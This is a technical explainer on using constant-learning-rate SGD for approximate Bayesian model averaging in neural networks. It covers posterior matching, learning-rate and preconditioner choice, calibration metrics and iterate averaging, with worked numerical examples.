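# Approximate Bayesian model averaging with constant-learning-rate SGD in deep networks

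## Posteriors, model averaging and SGD at a constant learning rate

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. At each step, it takes a small random batch of training examples, computes how changing the network's weights would affect the error on that batch, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate controls the size of this step. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate towards zero during training so that the weights settle. If they hold it constant, the weights keep moving around a good solution, and each position they pass through is a working network slightly different from the others.

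Approximate Bayesian model averaging with constant-rate SGD uses the fact that the weights keep moving during training. The practitioner either collects networks from the moving weights or fits a distribution to the weights and draws networks from it, then averages the networks' predictions. The aim is to get more trustworthy probabilities than a single network gives, with roughly the same amount of training. Calling the method Bayesian adds the claim that the moving weights behave like draws from the posterior, the probability distribution over weights that follows from the training data and a prior assumption.

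### The loss as a negative log posterior

A network has d weights, collected in a vector θ, and in modern image classifiers d runs into the millions. Given an input x, such as a photograph, the network returns a probability p(y | x, θ) for each possible label y. A Bayesian treatment begins with a prior p(θ), a distribution that encodes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data D, which consist of N labelled examples:

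p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

The left-hand side is the posterior. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to all N correct labels together.

Ordinary training already works with this quantity, in disguise. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, write the training loss as an average over examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ ℓₙ(θ), where ℓₙ(θ) = −log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ) − (1/N) log p(θ)

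Multiplied by N, this is the negative logarithm of the posterior plus a constant that does not depend on θ. The first term of ℓₙ is the cross-entropy loss, and the second is the prior's contribution, divided equally among the examples. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance α², then −log p(θ) equals ‖θ‖²/(2α²) plus a constant. Divided by N, this is the weight decay penalty with a coefficient of 1/(α²N), so anyone who trains with weight decay has chosen a prior, whether or not they meant to. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used a prior variance of 1/5 with 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. That corresponds to a weight decay of about 0.00012, which is an ordinary setting. The match is looser when SGD uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into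 the next, because the prior is then only implicit, though still roughly Gaussian.

Training that minimises L looks for the single most probable setting of the weights, the maximum a posteriori or MAP solution. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, insist that this is not yet Bayesian inference, since every prediction still comes from one θ. Two settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well and disagree about a new photograph, and the MAP solution keeps one of them and drops the other. Bayesian prediction uses all settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

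p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

This is Bayesian model averaging (BMA). For neural networks the integral has no closed form, so in practice one replaces it with an average over M networks, a Monte Carlo estimate:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, θₘ), with each θₘ drawn from the posterior

The average weights all M networks equally, and the posterior determines how often the draws land in each region of weight space. Each prediction requires M forward passes. Drawing the networks from the posterior is the difficult part.

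### What exact sampling costs

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods sample from a distribution by taking a random walk that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its probability. The reference method for neural networks is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface defined by the posterior, gives the particle a random push, simulates its path in many tiny steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point with a test that corrects for simulation errors. Each step needs the gradient on all N training examples, so it takes one epoch, a full pass through the training data.

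Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues carried this out for a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, but few others will because it takes so much computation. They set the length of each path to π/2 times the prior's standard deviation, or about 0.70. They used a step size of 0.00001 because larger steps make the simulation less accurate. In a trial run, the average acceptance probability was 72.2% at that size and 12.5% at fifty times that size. Each sample therefore took 70,248 steps, with one epoch per step. The researchers ran three chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 samples of each. Including the discarded samples, this took about 61 million epochs, spread over 512 of Google's TPU chips. Ordinary training of an image classifier on the same data takes a few hundred epochs. The researchers present HMC as a measuring tool and disclaim any practical use for it.

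The three chains agreed well on predictions. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the variance pooled over all chains was less than 1.1 times the variance within one chain. But for some individual weights the ratio was very large, so the chains were exploring different parts of weight space. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which studies smaller networks, concludes that sampling is feasible enough to be useful to science, but that a chain can look settled while exponentially slow changes remain hidden.

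Estimating the gradient from a small batch instead of the full data saves computation but introduces random error. SG-MCMC samplers, of which stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is the simplest, deal with this error by adding Gaussian noise of a known size and taking very small steps. Constant-rate SGD adds no noise beyond the minibatch error.

### Approach, then wander

With η for the learning rate and ĝ for the gradient on a batch of B examples, one step of SGD is

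θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ĝ(θₜ)

The weights after a given step are called an iterate. The average of ĝ over all possible batches equals the gradient on the whole training set, and the random difference between ĝ for a single batch and that full gradient is the gradient noise.

For a single weight θ with loss ½θ², a learning rate η of 0.1 and gradient noise with standard deviation 1, each SGD step multiplies the weight by 0.9 and adds noise with standard deviation 0.1. Without the noise, a weight starting at θ = 10 would shrink to 0.05 after 50 steps, which is less than the typical noise in a single step. From then on, the gradient pulls the weight towards zero about as fast as the noise pushes it away, and this balance lasts indefinitely. A conventional schedule ends at a point because it shrinks the noise along with η.

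Mandt and colleagues describe the same course for real models. SGD begins with a search phase about which little can be said in general, then moves fairly directly toward the optimum once the loss is roughly bowl-shaped. Finally, the iterates settle into a stationary distribution around the optimum, which is wider for a larger learning rate and narrower for a larger batch. Mandt and colleagues propose setting the learning rate and batch size to bring this distribution as close as possible to the posterior, so that the iterates can serve as approximate posterior samples.

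In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) found that a large network behaves in much the same way. They trained a Wide ResNet, a common image classifier, on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs at a fixed learning rate of 0.05. The individual iterates stayed near 65% test accuracy, far below the 80.8% of a conventional run. Averaging the weights from the end of each epoch, from epoch 140 onwards, gave a single network with 81.7% accuracy.

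### One iterate, the mean of the iterates, and the mean of the predictions

One can use the iterates from a run at a fixed learning rate in three ways, and the literature calls two of them "averaging". One can treat a single iterate as one draw θₘ from the posterior, which is a mediocre network on its own but useful as one member of an average. One can average the weights of many iterates into one network, as in the experiment just described. This is stochastic weight averaging (SWA), and each prediction takes one forward pass. Or one can keep M networks separate and average their predicted probabilities for each input, which is BMA and takes M forward passes.

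A classifier with one weight w shows how much the two averages can differ. It gives the answer "yes" probability σ(wx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function. Suppose the input is x = 1 and SGD has produced two iterates whose mean is 2.

| The two weights | Their predictions | Mean of the predictions | Prediction at the mean weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 2.1 | 0.870 and 0.891 | 0.8804 | 0.8808 | 0.0004 |
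| 1 and 3 | 0.731 and 0.953 | 0.842 | 0.881 | 0.039 |
| −1 and 5 | 0.269 and 0.993 | 0.631 | 0.881 | 0.250 |

Between the first row and the second, the weights move ten times further apart and the gap grows about a hundredfold. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues explain this with a Taylor expansion. The iterates' deviations from their mean add up to zero, so the first-order terms cancel and leave only terms in the squared distance, whereas the predictions of two individual networks differ at first order. They checked this on networks from a single run with a cyclical learning rate. Consecutive networks gave the same label to at most 87.3% of test images, while the average of the predictions and the network with averaged weights agreed on 95.3%. SWA can therefore replace averaging predictions, with less computation, when the iterates lie close together. The argument does not apply to networks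 from separate random starts, which lie far apart.

In the bottom row, the two networks disagree. Their mean prediction of 0.63 partly reflects this disagreement, but the prediction from the averaged weight does not. Further out, at x = 3, the networks predict 0.047 and almost 1. Their mean is 0.52, while the averaged weight gives 0.998. The HMC networks of Izmailov and colleagues (2021) behaved somewhat similarly. For some test images, the predicted probability of the true label swung between near 1 and near 0 along the chain. An average of such overconfident networks can still be well calibrated.

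The mean of the iterates also differs from any one of them for a geometric reason. Nearly all draws from a Gaussian in d dimensions lie close to a shell about √d standard deviations from the centre, which is a thousand standard deviations for a million weights. If the iterates are roughly Gaussian, each lies near the shell, while their mean lies near the centre, where the run never goes. The SWA network is therefore a good single network but a poor posterior sample, although Mandt and colleagues worked out conditions under which means over short stretches of a run can serve as samples.

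### Scoring probabilities

Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the most probable label is correct. Unlike three other scores, it doesn't take the size of the probabilities into account. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example of nine predictions over three classes, few enough to score by hand. The confidences (the probabilities of the predicted labels) are 0.51, 0.58, 0.63, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78, 0.83, 0.85 and 0.92. The predictions at 0.51, 0.63 and 0.92 are wrong, and they gave the true label probabilities of only 0.05, 0.03 and 0.04, respectively. Accuracy is therefore 6 out of 9, or 0.67.

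Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p over the test set, where p is the probability given to the true label. Lower is better. Some papers report the log predictive density, which is NLL with the sign reversed. The nine predictions have an NLL of 1.30, and the three errors account for 83% of the total. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) criticize NLL for this sensitivity to small probabilities. The Brier score is less sensitive to them. It squares the difference between each predicted probability and the truth (1 for the true label, 0 for the others) and averages over classes and examples, which gives 0.20 here. Papers that sum over the classes would report 0.60.

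A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so of a hundred predictions made with confidence 0.8, eighty should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into equal-width bins by confidence, then average the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Pavlovic's example below uses five bins, of which the lowest two are empty.

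| Confidence | Predictions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference | Share × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of about 0.104. The same nine predictions in ten bins give 0.176, so ECE figures are comparable only when the binning is the same. Fifteen bins are usual, according to *Beyond ECE* (2026). A worse defect is that useless predictions can get a perfect ECE. If seven animals in ten are cats, a model that answers "cat, 70%" every time has an ECE of zero. Unlike ECE, NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that the true probabilities achieve the best expected score, so it makes sense to read ECE only alongside one of them.

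Accuracy isn't a substitute for NLL either. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, its test error fell from 29% to 27% over a stretch of training in which its NLL got worse. The difference matters for model averaging, as the one-weight classifier shows. In the bottom row of its table, the mean prediction has an NLL of 0.46 if the answer is "yes" and 1.00 if it is "no", while the averaged weight has NLLs of 0.13 and 2.13. Averaging the predictions gives a lower NLL on average only if "no" is right more than about 23% of the time, so the disagreement between the networks has to reflect real doubt about the answer.

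### Where the method came from

Averaging the iterates of SGD goes back to Ruppert in 1988 and to Polyak and Juditsky, who proved in 1992 that it converges as fast as any stochastic gradient method can. They worked on convex problems and wanted a better estimate of one optimum. Bayesian neural networks developed separately; Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace them to MacKay in 1992 and Neal in 1995. Welling and Teh brought the two lines closer in 2011 with SGLD, which adds noise to small-batch training so that it samples from the posterior. In 2017 Mandt and colleagues dropped the added noise and asked how well plain SGD could approximate the posterior with a learning rate chosen for that purpose. SWA followed in 2018 as a way to improve accuracy. A year later Maddox and colleagues introduced SWA-Gaussian (SWAG), which uses the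 same kind of run to estimate both the mean and the spread of the iterates, then draws networks from the resulting Gaussian. They based it on the 2017 analysis even though their own checks showed that its assumptions do not hold in deep networks.

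## Choosing the learning rate that matches the iterates to the posterior

For a given batch size B, a formula gives the learning rate η that matches the iterates to the posterior. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei introduced it in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016), and a year later Mandt and colleagues extended the argument to momentum and iterate averaging.

### Four assumptions about SGD near a minimum

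We can shift the coordinates so that the minimum of the loss is at θ = 0. A minibatch gradient is an average over B randomly chosen examples, so the central limit theorem suggests that its error is roughly Gaussian. If C is the covariance of a single example's gradient, the error on a batch has covariance C/B. Mandt and colleagues assume that the error is exactly Gaussian and that C stays the same wherever the iterates go. C is constant in the simplest model, where θ estimates the mean of some data points, because moving θ shifts every example's gradient by the same amount. In linear regression C depends on θ, so treating it as constant is reasonable only if the iterates stay in a small region.

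They also assume that the loss in this region is quadratic, L(θ) = ½ θᵀHθ, where H is the curvature matrix and the loss rises in every direction away from the minimum. They justify this by noting that a noisy process usually takes exponentially long to climb out of a deep minimum, so the iterates have time to settle. With a quadratic loss, the iterates also average to the minimum, which is not guaranteed when the loss is lopsided. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train image generators, gives the example of the loss x²/2 + a(sin x − x) with a between 0 and 1. Its minimum is at 0, but the mean of the iterates stays above 0 however long the run lasts.

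Finally, the steps must be small enough to treat the jumps as continuous motion. With all four assumptions in place, SGD becomes

dθ = −ηHθ dt + (η/√B) C^½ dW

where one unit of time is one SGD step, C^½ is the matrix whose square is C, and W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. This is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which physicists use for a particle on a spring that molecules keep jostling. Its stationary distribution is known exactly. It is a Gaussian centred on the minimum, so only its covariance Σ remains to be found. Deep networks violate several of the assumptions, but small regression models can come close to satisfying them.

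### How far the iterates spread

In one unit of time, the pull towards the minimum shrinks the covariance of the iterates by η(ΣH + HΣ), and the noise adds (η²/B)C. In the stationary distribution these two changes cancel, which gives the spread equation:

ΣH + HΣ = (η/B) C

Consider a network with two weights, trained on N = 50,000 examples in batches of 100. Let H and C both be diag(1, 0.01), so the loss curves a hundred times more sharply along the first weight than along the second. Setting C equal to H is a common simplification. The two matrices agree near the minimum when the data come from the model, though Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call the approximation somewhat crude.

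When H and C are diagonal, the spread equation splits into one equation per weight. The iterates of a weight with curvature h and gradient variance c have variance ηc/(2Bh). Here c/h is 1 for both weights, so both have variance η/200 and the iterates form a round cloud.

The posterior density is proportional to exp(−N L(θ)), which for a quadratic loss is a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹/N. The steep weight has posterior variance 1/50,000 = 0.00002 and the flat weight has 0.002, a hundred times as much, because the data constrain the flat weight less. The SGD iterates have the same variance in both directions whatever the learning rate, so tuning it can only match the overall size of the posterior, not its shape.

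### The matched learning rate

Mandt and colleagues measure the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(θ) − log f(θ) over draws from q. Here q is the stationary distribution of SGD and f is the posterior. The divergence is zero only when the two are identical. For two Gaussians with the same mean it is

KL(q‖f) = ½ [N tr(HΣ) − log|NH| − log|Σ| − d]

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and |·| is the determinant. Two facts make the dependence on η explicit. Taking the trace of both sides of the spread equation gives 2 tr(HΣ) = (η/B) tr(C), so the first term equals (ηN/2B) tr(C). The equation also makes Σ proportional to η/B, so log|Σ| equals d log(η/B) plus a constant. Therefore

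KL(q‖f) = ½ [(ηN/2B) tr(C) − d log(η/B)] + constant

The first term penalises iterates that spread too far, and the second penalises iterates that spread too little. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives N tr(C)/(2B) = d/η, and so

η* = 2 (B/N) · d / tr(C)

The matching learning rate depends only on the batch size B, the number of examples and tr(C)/d, the average gradient variance per weight. It does not depend on the curvature. Only the ratio η/B affects the match, so a practitioner can also keep the learning rate fixed and change the batch size.

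For the two weights, tr(C) is 1.01 and η* is 2 × 0.002 × 2/1.01, or about 0.0079. The iterates then have a variance of about 0.00004 along each weight, which is twice the posterior variance for the steep weight and a fiftieth of it for the flat one. At η = 0.1, a common starting rate for image classifiers, the variance is 0.0005, which is 25 times the posterior variance for the steep weight and a quarter of it for the flat one. Matching the posterior at η = 0.1 as well as η* does would require batches of about 1,260 examples.

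The best match leaves the flat weight's variance fifty times too small because the divergence penalizes excess variance more heavily than insufficient variance. Each weight contributes ½(r − log r − 1) to the divergence, where r is the ratio of its iterate variance to its posterior variance. This grows in proportion to r when r is large, but only as the logarithm of 1/r when r is small. A variance fifty times too small adds 1.47 to the divergence, while one fifty times too large would add 22.5. Minimizing the divergence therefore tends to make the iterates too narrow in the flat directions rather than too wide in the steep ones. This is a drawback for model averaging, since the posterior's networks differ most from one another in the flat directions.

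The reverse divergence, KL(f‖q), instead penalizes too little variance more heavily than too much. Mandt and colleagues derive its optimal rate as (2B/(Nd)) tr(C⁻¹), which is 0.202 in the example, about 25 times η*. The iterates would then have 50 times the posterior variance along the steep weight and half of it along the flat one. This formula holds only if H and Σ commute, meaning that they share the same axes, as they do here. Since that rarely happens in practice, Mandt and colleagues use KL(q‖f). But two reasonable definitions of "closest" give learning rates that differ by a factor of 25 here, which is a reason not to treat η* as the one correct learning rate.

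### Temperature

A tempered posterior is proportional to exp(−N L(θ)/T), where T is the temperature. For a quadratic loss its covariance is T·H⁻¹/N, so T multiplies every posterior variance by the same number. The ratios in the example are therefore temperatures, one for each direction. With diagonal H and C,

T = ηNc/(2B)

At η = 0.1 the steep weight has a temperature of 25 and the flat weight a temperature of 0.25. At η* the temperatures are about 2 and 0.02. Their mean is exactly 1, as it always is at η*, because η* makes N tr(HΣ) equal to d. So η* is the learning rate at which SGD's iterates fit the training data as well, on average, as posterior samples do, with an average training loss d/(2N) above the minimum in both cases.

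Papers often describe the stationary distribution of SGD as a tempered posterior, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) does for small steps and small batches. A single temperature T is correct only if the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions, so that C is a multiple of the identity matrix. When C resembles H, the temperature is higher in steep directions than in flat ones.

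### Checking the small-step approximation

For one weight, it is easy to do without the continuous approximation. Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηh and adds noise with variance η²c/B, so the stationary variance σ² satisfies

σ² = (1 − ηh)²σ² + η²c/B, which gives σ² = ηc / (Bh(2 − ηh))

Hu and colleagues derive the same expression, as do Liu and colleagues, who also give the version for many weights, ΣH + HΣ − ηHΣH = (η/B)C. The continuous formula has 2 where the exact one has 2 − ηh, so it always underestimates the variance. For the steep weight at η = 0.1, the exact variance is 0.000526, compared with 0.0005 from the continuous formula, which raises the ratio from 25 to 26.3. At η* the correction is 0.4%, and for the flat weight it is negligible at either rate. Liu and colleagues also give a corrected equation for the optimal learning rate. Its solution for this example is 0.00789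 instead of 0.00792.

The continuous approximation fails when ηh is close to 2, because the exact variance becomes infinite there while the approximate variance stays finite. Liu and colleagues simulated a single weight with curvature 1, using 10,000 independent runs of 1,000 steps for each learning rate. The exact formula fitted the observed variance at all stable learning rates, while the continuous formula was acceptable only for ηh below 1. They also trained a linear regression on 1,000 examples with batches of 100. The exact formula slightly overestimated the variance in that experiment, which they attribute to the assumption that C is proportional to H.

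Their derivation needs neither Gaussian noise nor a constant C, only a finite average noise covariance in the stationary state. Two other groups have made the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck limit rigorous. In *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics*, Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2022) let the step size shrink as the number of examples grows. They prove that the whole path of the iterates approaches an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, even if the loss is not convex and the model is wrong. Their theorem confirms the 2017 result, which they describe as a conjecture from heuristic reasoning, and some of the tuning advice, but they reject the 2017 paper's claim about averages of iterates. In *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD*, Keslin and Wu (2026) prove a similar limit for gradient noise with heavy tails, where the sum of many small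 steps is nearly Gaussian even if no single step is. In all of these results the learning rate shrinks to zero in the limit, so they give no guarantee for a large fixed rate in a network with more weights than training examples.

### Momentum

Most practitioners run SGD with momentum, carrying a fraction m of each update (typically 0.9) into the next. Mandt and colleagues repeat the derivation for this case and find the same spread equation with η/(1 − m) in place of η:

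ΣH + HΣ = (η/((1 − m)B)) C

Momentum scales the covariance of the iterates without changing its shape. With m = 0.9, the variance is ten times larger at the same η, so the learning rate that matches the posterior is ten times smaller, or about 0.0008 in the example. A practitioner who uses η* without this correction will sample at ten times the intended temperature.

Many combinations of η, m and B give the same stationary distribution, but some work better in practice. The exact calculation by Liu and colleagues replaces ηh with ηh/(1 + m) in the correction for finite steps. For the steep weight with η = 0.01 and m = 0.9, whose spread in the continuous theory is the same as for plain SGD at 0.1, the correction falls from 5.3% to 0.3%. Momentum can also stabilise a run that would otherwise diverge. At ηh = 2.75 plain SGD diverges, but the exact theory predicts a finite variance once m exceeds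 0.375, and in their simulations the variance blew up as m fell towards that value. However, setting m very close to 1 with η/(1 − m) held fixed makes successive iterates more strongly correlated, so a run of a given length has fewer effectively independent samples.

### A different step size for each direction

To fix the shape of the cloud, SGD needs a different step size in each direction. Replace the learning rate with a matrix P, called a preconditioner, so that each step is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − P ĝ(θₜ). The same balance between pull and noise now gives

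PHΣ + ΣHP = (1/B) PCP

The preconditioner that minimises the KL divergence is

P* = (2B/N) C⁻¹

Since CP* = (2B/N) times the identity, substituting P* into the right-hand side of the equation for Σ gives (2/N)P*. With the posterior covariance Σ = H⁻¹/N, each of the two terms on the left becomes P*/N, so the two sides are equal. Under the four assumptions, the iterates are therefore draws from the posterior. With P*, SGD takes long steps in directions with little gradient noise and short steps in directions with a lot of it, which gives every direction a temperature of 1.

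In the example, P* sets the step size to 0.004 for the steep weight and 0.4 for the flat one. This also speeds up sampling. A deviation in a direction with curvature h shrinks to about a third of its size in 1/(ηh) steps. At the single rate η*, that takes 126 steps for the steep weight and 12,600 steps (25 epochs) for the flat one. With P*, it takes 250 steps (half an epoch) for both.

A diagonal P, with one step size per weight, takes less computation. Mandt and colleagues give 2B/(N·Cₖₖ) as the best choice for weight k. They also consider dividing by the square root of Cₖₖ instead, as the optimisers AdaGrad and RMSProp do. The matched overall rate is then 2dB/(N tr(CG⁻¹)), where G is the diagonal matrix of these square roots. The table applies these rules to the two weights.

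| Rule | Step size, steep and flat | Temperature, steep and flat | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rate of 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 25 and 0.25 | 10.7 |
| Single rate η* | 0.0079 and 0.0079 | 1.98 and 0.02 | 1.62 |
| Square-root preconditioner | 0.0073 and 0.073 | 1.82 and 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Diagonal or full preconditioner | 0.004 and 0.4 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

The diagonal preconditioner gives the exact posterior here only because each weight lies along a steep or a flat direction. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the steep direction the sum of the two weights and the flat direction their difference. C then has 0.505 in both diagonal entries and 0.495 in both off-diagonal entries. The diagonal rule now gives both weights the step size 0.004/0.505 = 0.0079, which is η* again, so it loses all its benefit. The full preconditioner still gives the exact posterior.

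The derivation of the diagonal rule also has a gap. Mandt and colleagues write Σ as a product of P and a second matrix, and treat the determinant of the second matrix as independent of P. This holds when H and C are both diagonal or proportional to each other, but not, for example, when H is the identity and C has off-diagonal entries. In general, the diagonal rule is therefore only approximately optimal. The result for the full matrix doesn't need this step, because the substitution above proves it directly.

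### Measurements on three small models

Mandt and colleagues tested the rules on three public data sets. They fitted linear regressions to wine ratings (4,898 examples, 11 features) and to protein structure data (45,730 examples, 8 features), and a logistic regression to skin segmentation data (245,057 examples, 3 features). The batch size was 100 for wine and protein and 10,000 for skin. They fitted a Gaussian to the iterates of each method and computed its KL divergence from a Gaussian approximation to the posterior.

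The comparison includes SGLD at its largest stable step size and stochastic gradient Fisher scoring, which extends SGLD with a preconditioner based on the gradient covariance (Ahn, Korattikara and Welling, 2012, *Bayesian Posterior Sampling via Stochastic Gradient Fisher Scoring*). The last row is black-box variational inference, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior by gradient-based optimisation. Lower values are better.

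| Method | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate SGD at η* | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
| The same, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| The same, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| SGLD | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |
| Fisher scoring, diagonal | 12.8 | 0.864 | 597.4 |
| Fisher scoring, full | 0.8 | 0.005 | 1.3 |
| Black-box variational inference | 44.7 | 5.74 | 478.1 |

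With the full preconditioner, SGD comes closer to the posterior than SGLD on all three data sets, and about as close as full Fisher scoring. The remaining gap of 0.7 on wine is probably due to the finite step size. Wine is the smallest data set, so its posterior is wide and the matched steps are large.

Mandt and colleagues conclude that the preconditioner matters more than the artificial noise that SG-MCMC methods add, which is fair when the preconditioner is a full matrix. But SGLD, which had no preconditioner, came much closer to the posterior on wine and protein than SGD with a diagonal one. On protein, the divergence was 4.5 for SGLD and 678.4 for SGD. So when the full matrix is impractical, the added noise can make a large difference, as it did on two of the three data sets.

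Some of the numbers do not fit the theory. A diagonal preconditioner can always reproduce a single learning rate, so the best diagonal preconditioner should never do worse, but on skin its divergence was 0.921, against 0.471 for the single rate. An error in the estimate of C or the gap in the diagonal rule could explain this. The protein result for plain SGD is stranger. At η* the theory reduces the divergence to −½ log|NHΣ|. For wine, a divergence of 18.7 over 11 weights would mean that the iterates typically have about a thirtieth of the posterior variance, which is plausible given the two-weight example. For protein, 1000.9 over 8 weights would mean a variance smaller by a factor of about e²⁵⁰, which is absurd. The iterates must have been too wide in some direction, or not yet centred on the minimum. Mandt and colleagues report very good agreement between the predicted and observed covariances,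 but they discuss the plots only for wine and skin.

A more recent test also favours preconditioning. Sui, Jia and Li (2026), in *Stochastic gradient descent based variational inference for infinite-dimensional inverse problems*, apply the method to recovering an unknown function from 20 noisy measurements. They derive the KL-optimal rate directly for discrete steps. They add artificial noise to the full gradient, which lets them choose the noise covariance. They compared the results with those of a slow but accurate sampler that solved 500,000 differential equations. With a single learning rate, the method solved 4,000 equations and the covariance matrix of its samples had a relative error of 2.31. With a preconditioner, it solved 6,600 and the error was 0.17.

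The matched rate η* can also be used to choose the strength of the prior, and hence the weight decay. Mandt and colleagues did this by keeping the learning rate for the weights at η* while lowering the one for the prior strength. Minimising the loss over the weights and the prior strength together fails, because the loss is lowest when all weights are zero and the prior is infinitely strong. On two classification data sets, their method chose values similar to those from black-box variational inference, without the repeated training runs that cross-validation requires.

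### Estimating the gradient noise

All the rules need C, which one can estimate during the run. Mandt and colleagues adapt a recipe from Ahn and colleagues. At step t, take the gradient ĝ₁ of the first example in the batch and the gradient ĝ of the whole batch, and update a running average:

Cₜ = (1 − κₜ) Cₜ₋₁ + κₜ (ĝ₁ − ĝ)(ĝ₁ − ĝ)ᵀ

The weight κₜ decreases like 1/t. The prior contributes the same amount to every example's gradient, so it cancels in the difference between the first example's gradient and the batch gradient. Because the first example is also part of the batch, the average is too small by a fraction 1/B, which is 1% for B = 100.

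A single learning rate requires only the trace of C, which is the average squared length of ĝ₁ − ĝ. Estimating it takes one extra gradient per step and one stored number. In the two-weight example this average would be about 1.00, which gives an η* of 0.0080. Since κₜ = 1/t gives all past steps equal weight, it makes sense to start the average only after the loss has levelled off, so that gradients from the search phase don't distort it. Ahn and colleagues prove that such an average converges to the right matrix, up to terms of order 1/N, but only on the assumption that the iterates already come from the posterior. The estimate and the sampler depend on each other, but Mandt and colleagues report that the procedure works well in practice.

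A diagonal preconditioner needs one running average per weight, which is about what AdaGrad and RMSProp already store. A full one needs d² numbers for d weights. For a million weights, that is 10¹² numbers, or 4 terabytes in 32-bit precision. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of d³ = 10¹⁸ operations per step. Ahn and colleagues describe a shortcut that reduces this to about Bd², or 10¹⁴ operations for batches of B = 100. An ordinary SGD step takes on the order of Bd = 10⁸. Dividing the weights into blocks and ignoring the correlations between blocks also takes less computation, but it loses part of the posterior's shape.

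More computing power would not solve the whole problem, because the covariance of N gradients has rank at most N − 1. With 50,000 training examples and a million weights, C therefore has no inverse. Mandt and colleagues assume that C has full rank and suggest adding a little Gaussian noise to the gradients if it doesn't. Without that noise, the iterates have zero variance along at least 950,000 directions, whereas the posterior has positive variance along all of them.

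## Using averages of iterates as posterior samples

A full preconditioner gives the distribution of the iterates the same shape as the posterior, but it takes too much memory for a large network. Mandt and colleagues propose a second correction that needs no matrix. Their Iterate Averaging Stochastic Gradient sampler runs SGD at a fixed learning rate until the iterates have settled. It then splits the rest of the run into windows of N/B steps, or one pass through the data, and uses the mean of the iterates in each window as one sample. The only addition to ordinary training is keeping a running mean.

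### Why a one-epoch mean has nearly the posterior's covariance

The derivation keeps the four assumptions behind η* and adds one: the data set is large and comes from the model itself, so that the posterior is Gaussian and H = C. Consider one direction with curvature h and gradient variance c, and a window of s steps. A single iterate has variance v = ηc/(2Bh). Two iterates k steps apart have correlation e^(−ηhk), because the pull towards the minimum shrinks every deviation at the rate ηh. The variance of the window mean is the average covariance over all pairs of steps in the window, which works out to

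variance of the mean = (2v/u) · [1 − (1 − e⁻ᵘ)/u], where u = ηhs

The number u is the length of the window in units of 1/(ηh) steps, the time a deviation takes to shrink to about a third. Substituting v turns 2v/u into c/(h²Bs). For a one-epoch window, Bs = N, so

variance of the mean = c/(Nh²) · [1 − (1 − e⁻ᵘ)/u], where u = ηhN/B

The learning rate cancels out of the first factor because a larger η spreads the iterates more widely but also makes their autocorrelation decay faster. When c = h, the first factor equals the posterior variance, 1/(Nh).

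The bracket is a correction factor between 0 and 1, so the distribution of the window mean is never too wide. The factor is about 1 − 1/u for large u. For small u it is about u/2, because the iterates hardly move during the window and their mean is little better than a single iterate.

In the two-weight example, one epoch is 500 steps, so at η = 0.1, u is 50 for the steep weight and 0.5 for the flat one. The window mean therefore has 98% of the posterior variance along the steep weight and 21% along the flat one. Single iterates at the same rate have 25 times the posterior variance along the steep weight and a quarter of it along the flat one, so averaging brings the steep weight's variance close to the posterior's and makes the flat weight's slightly worse. The KL divergence from the posterior falls from 10.7 to 0.38, well below the 1.62 of single iterates at η*.

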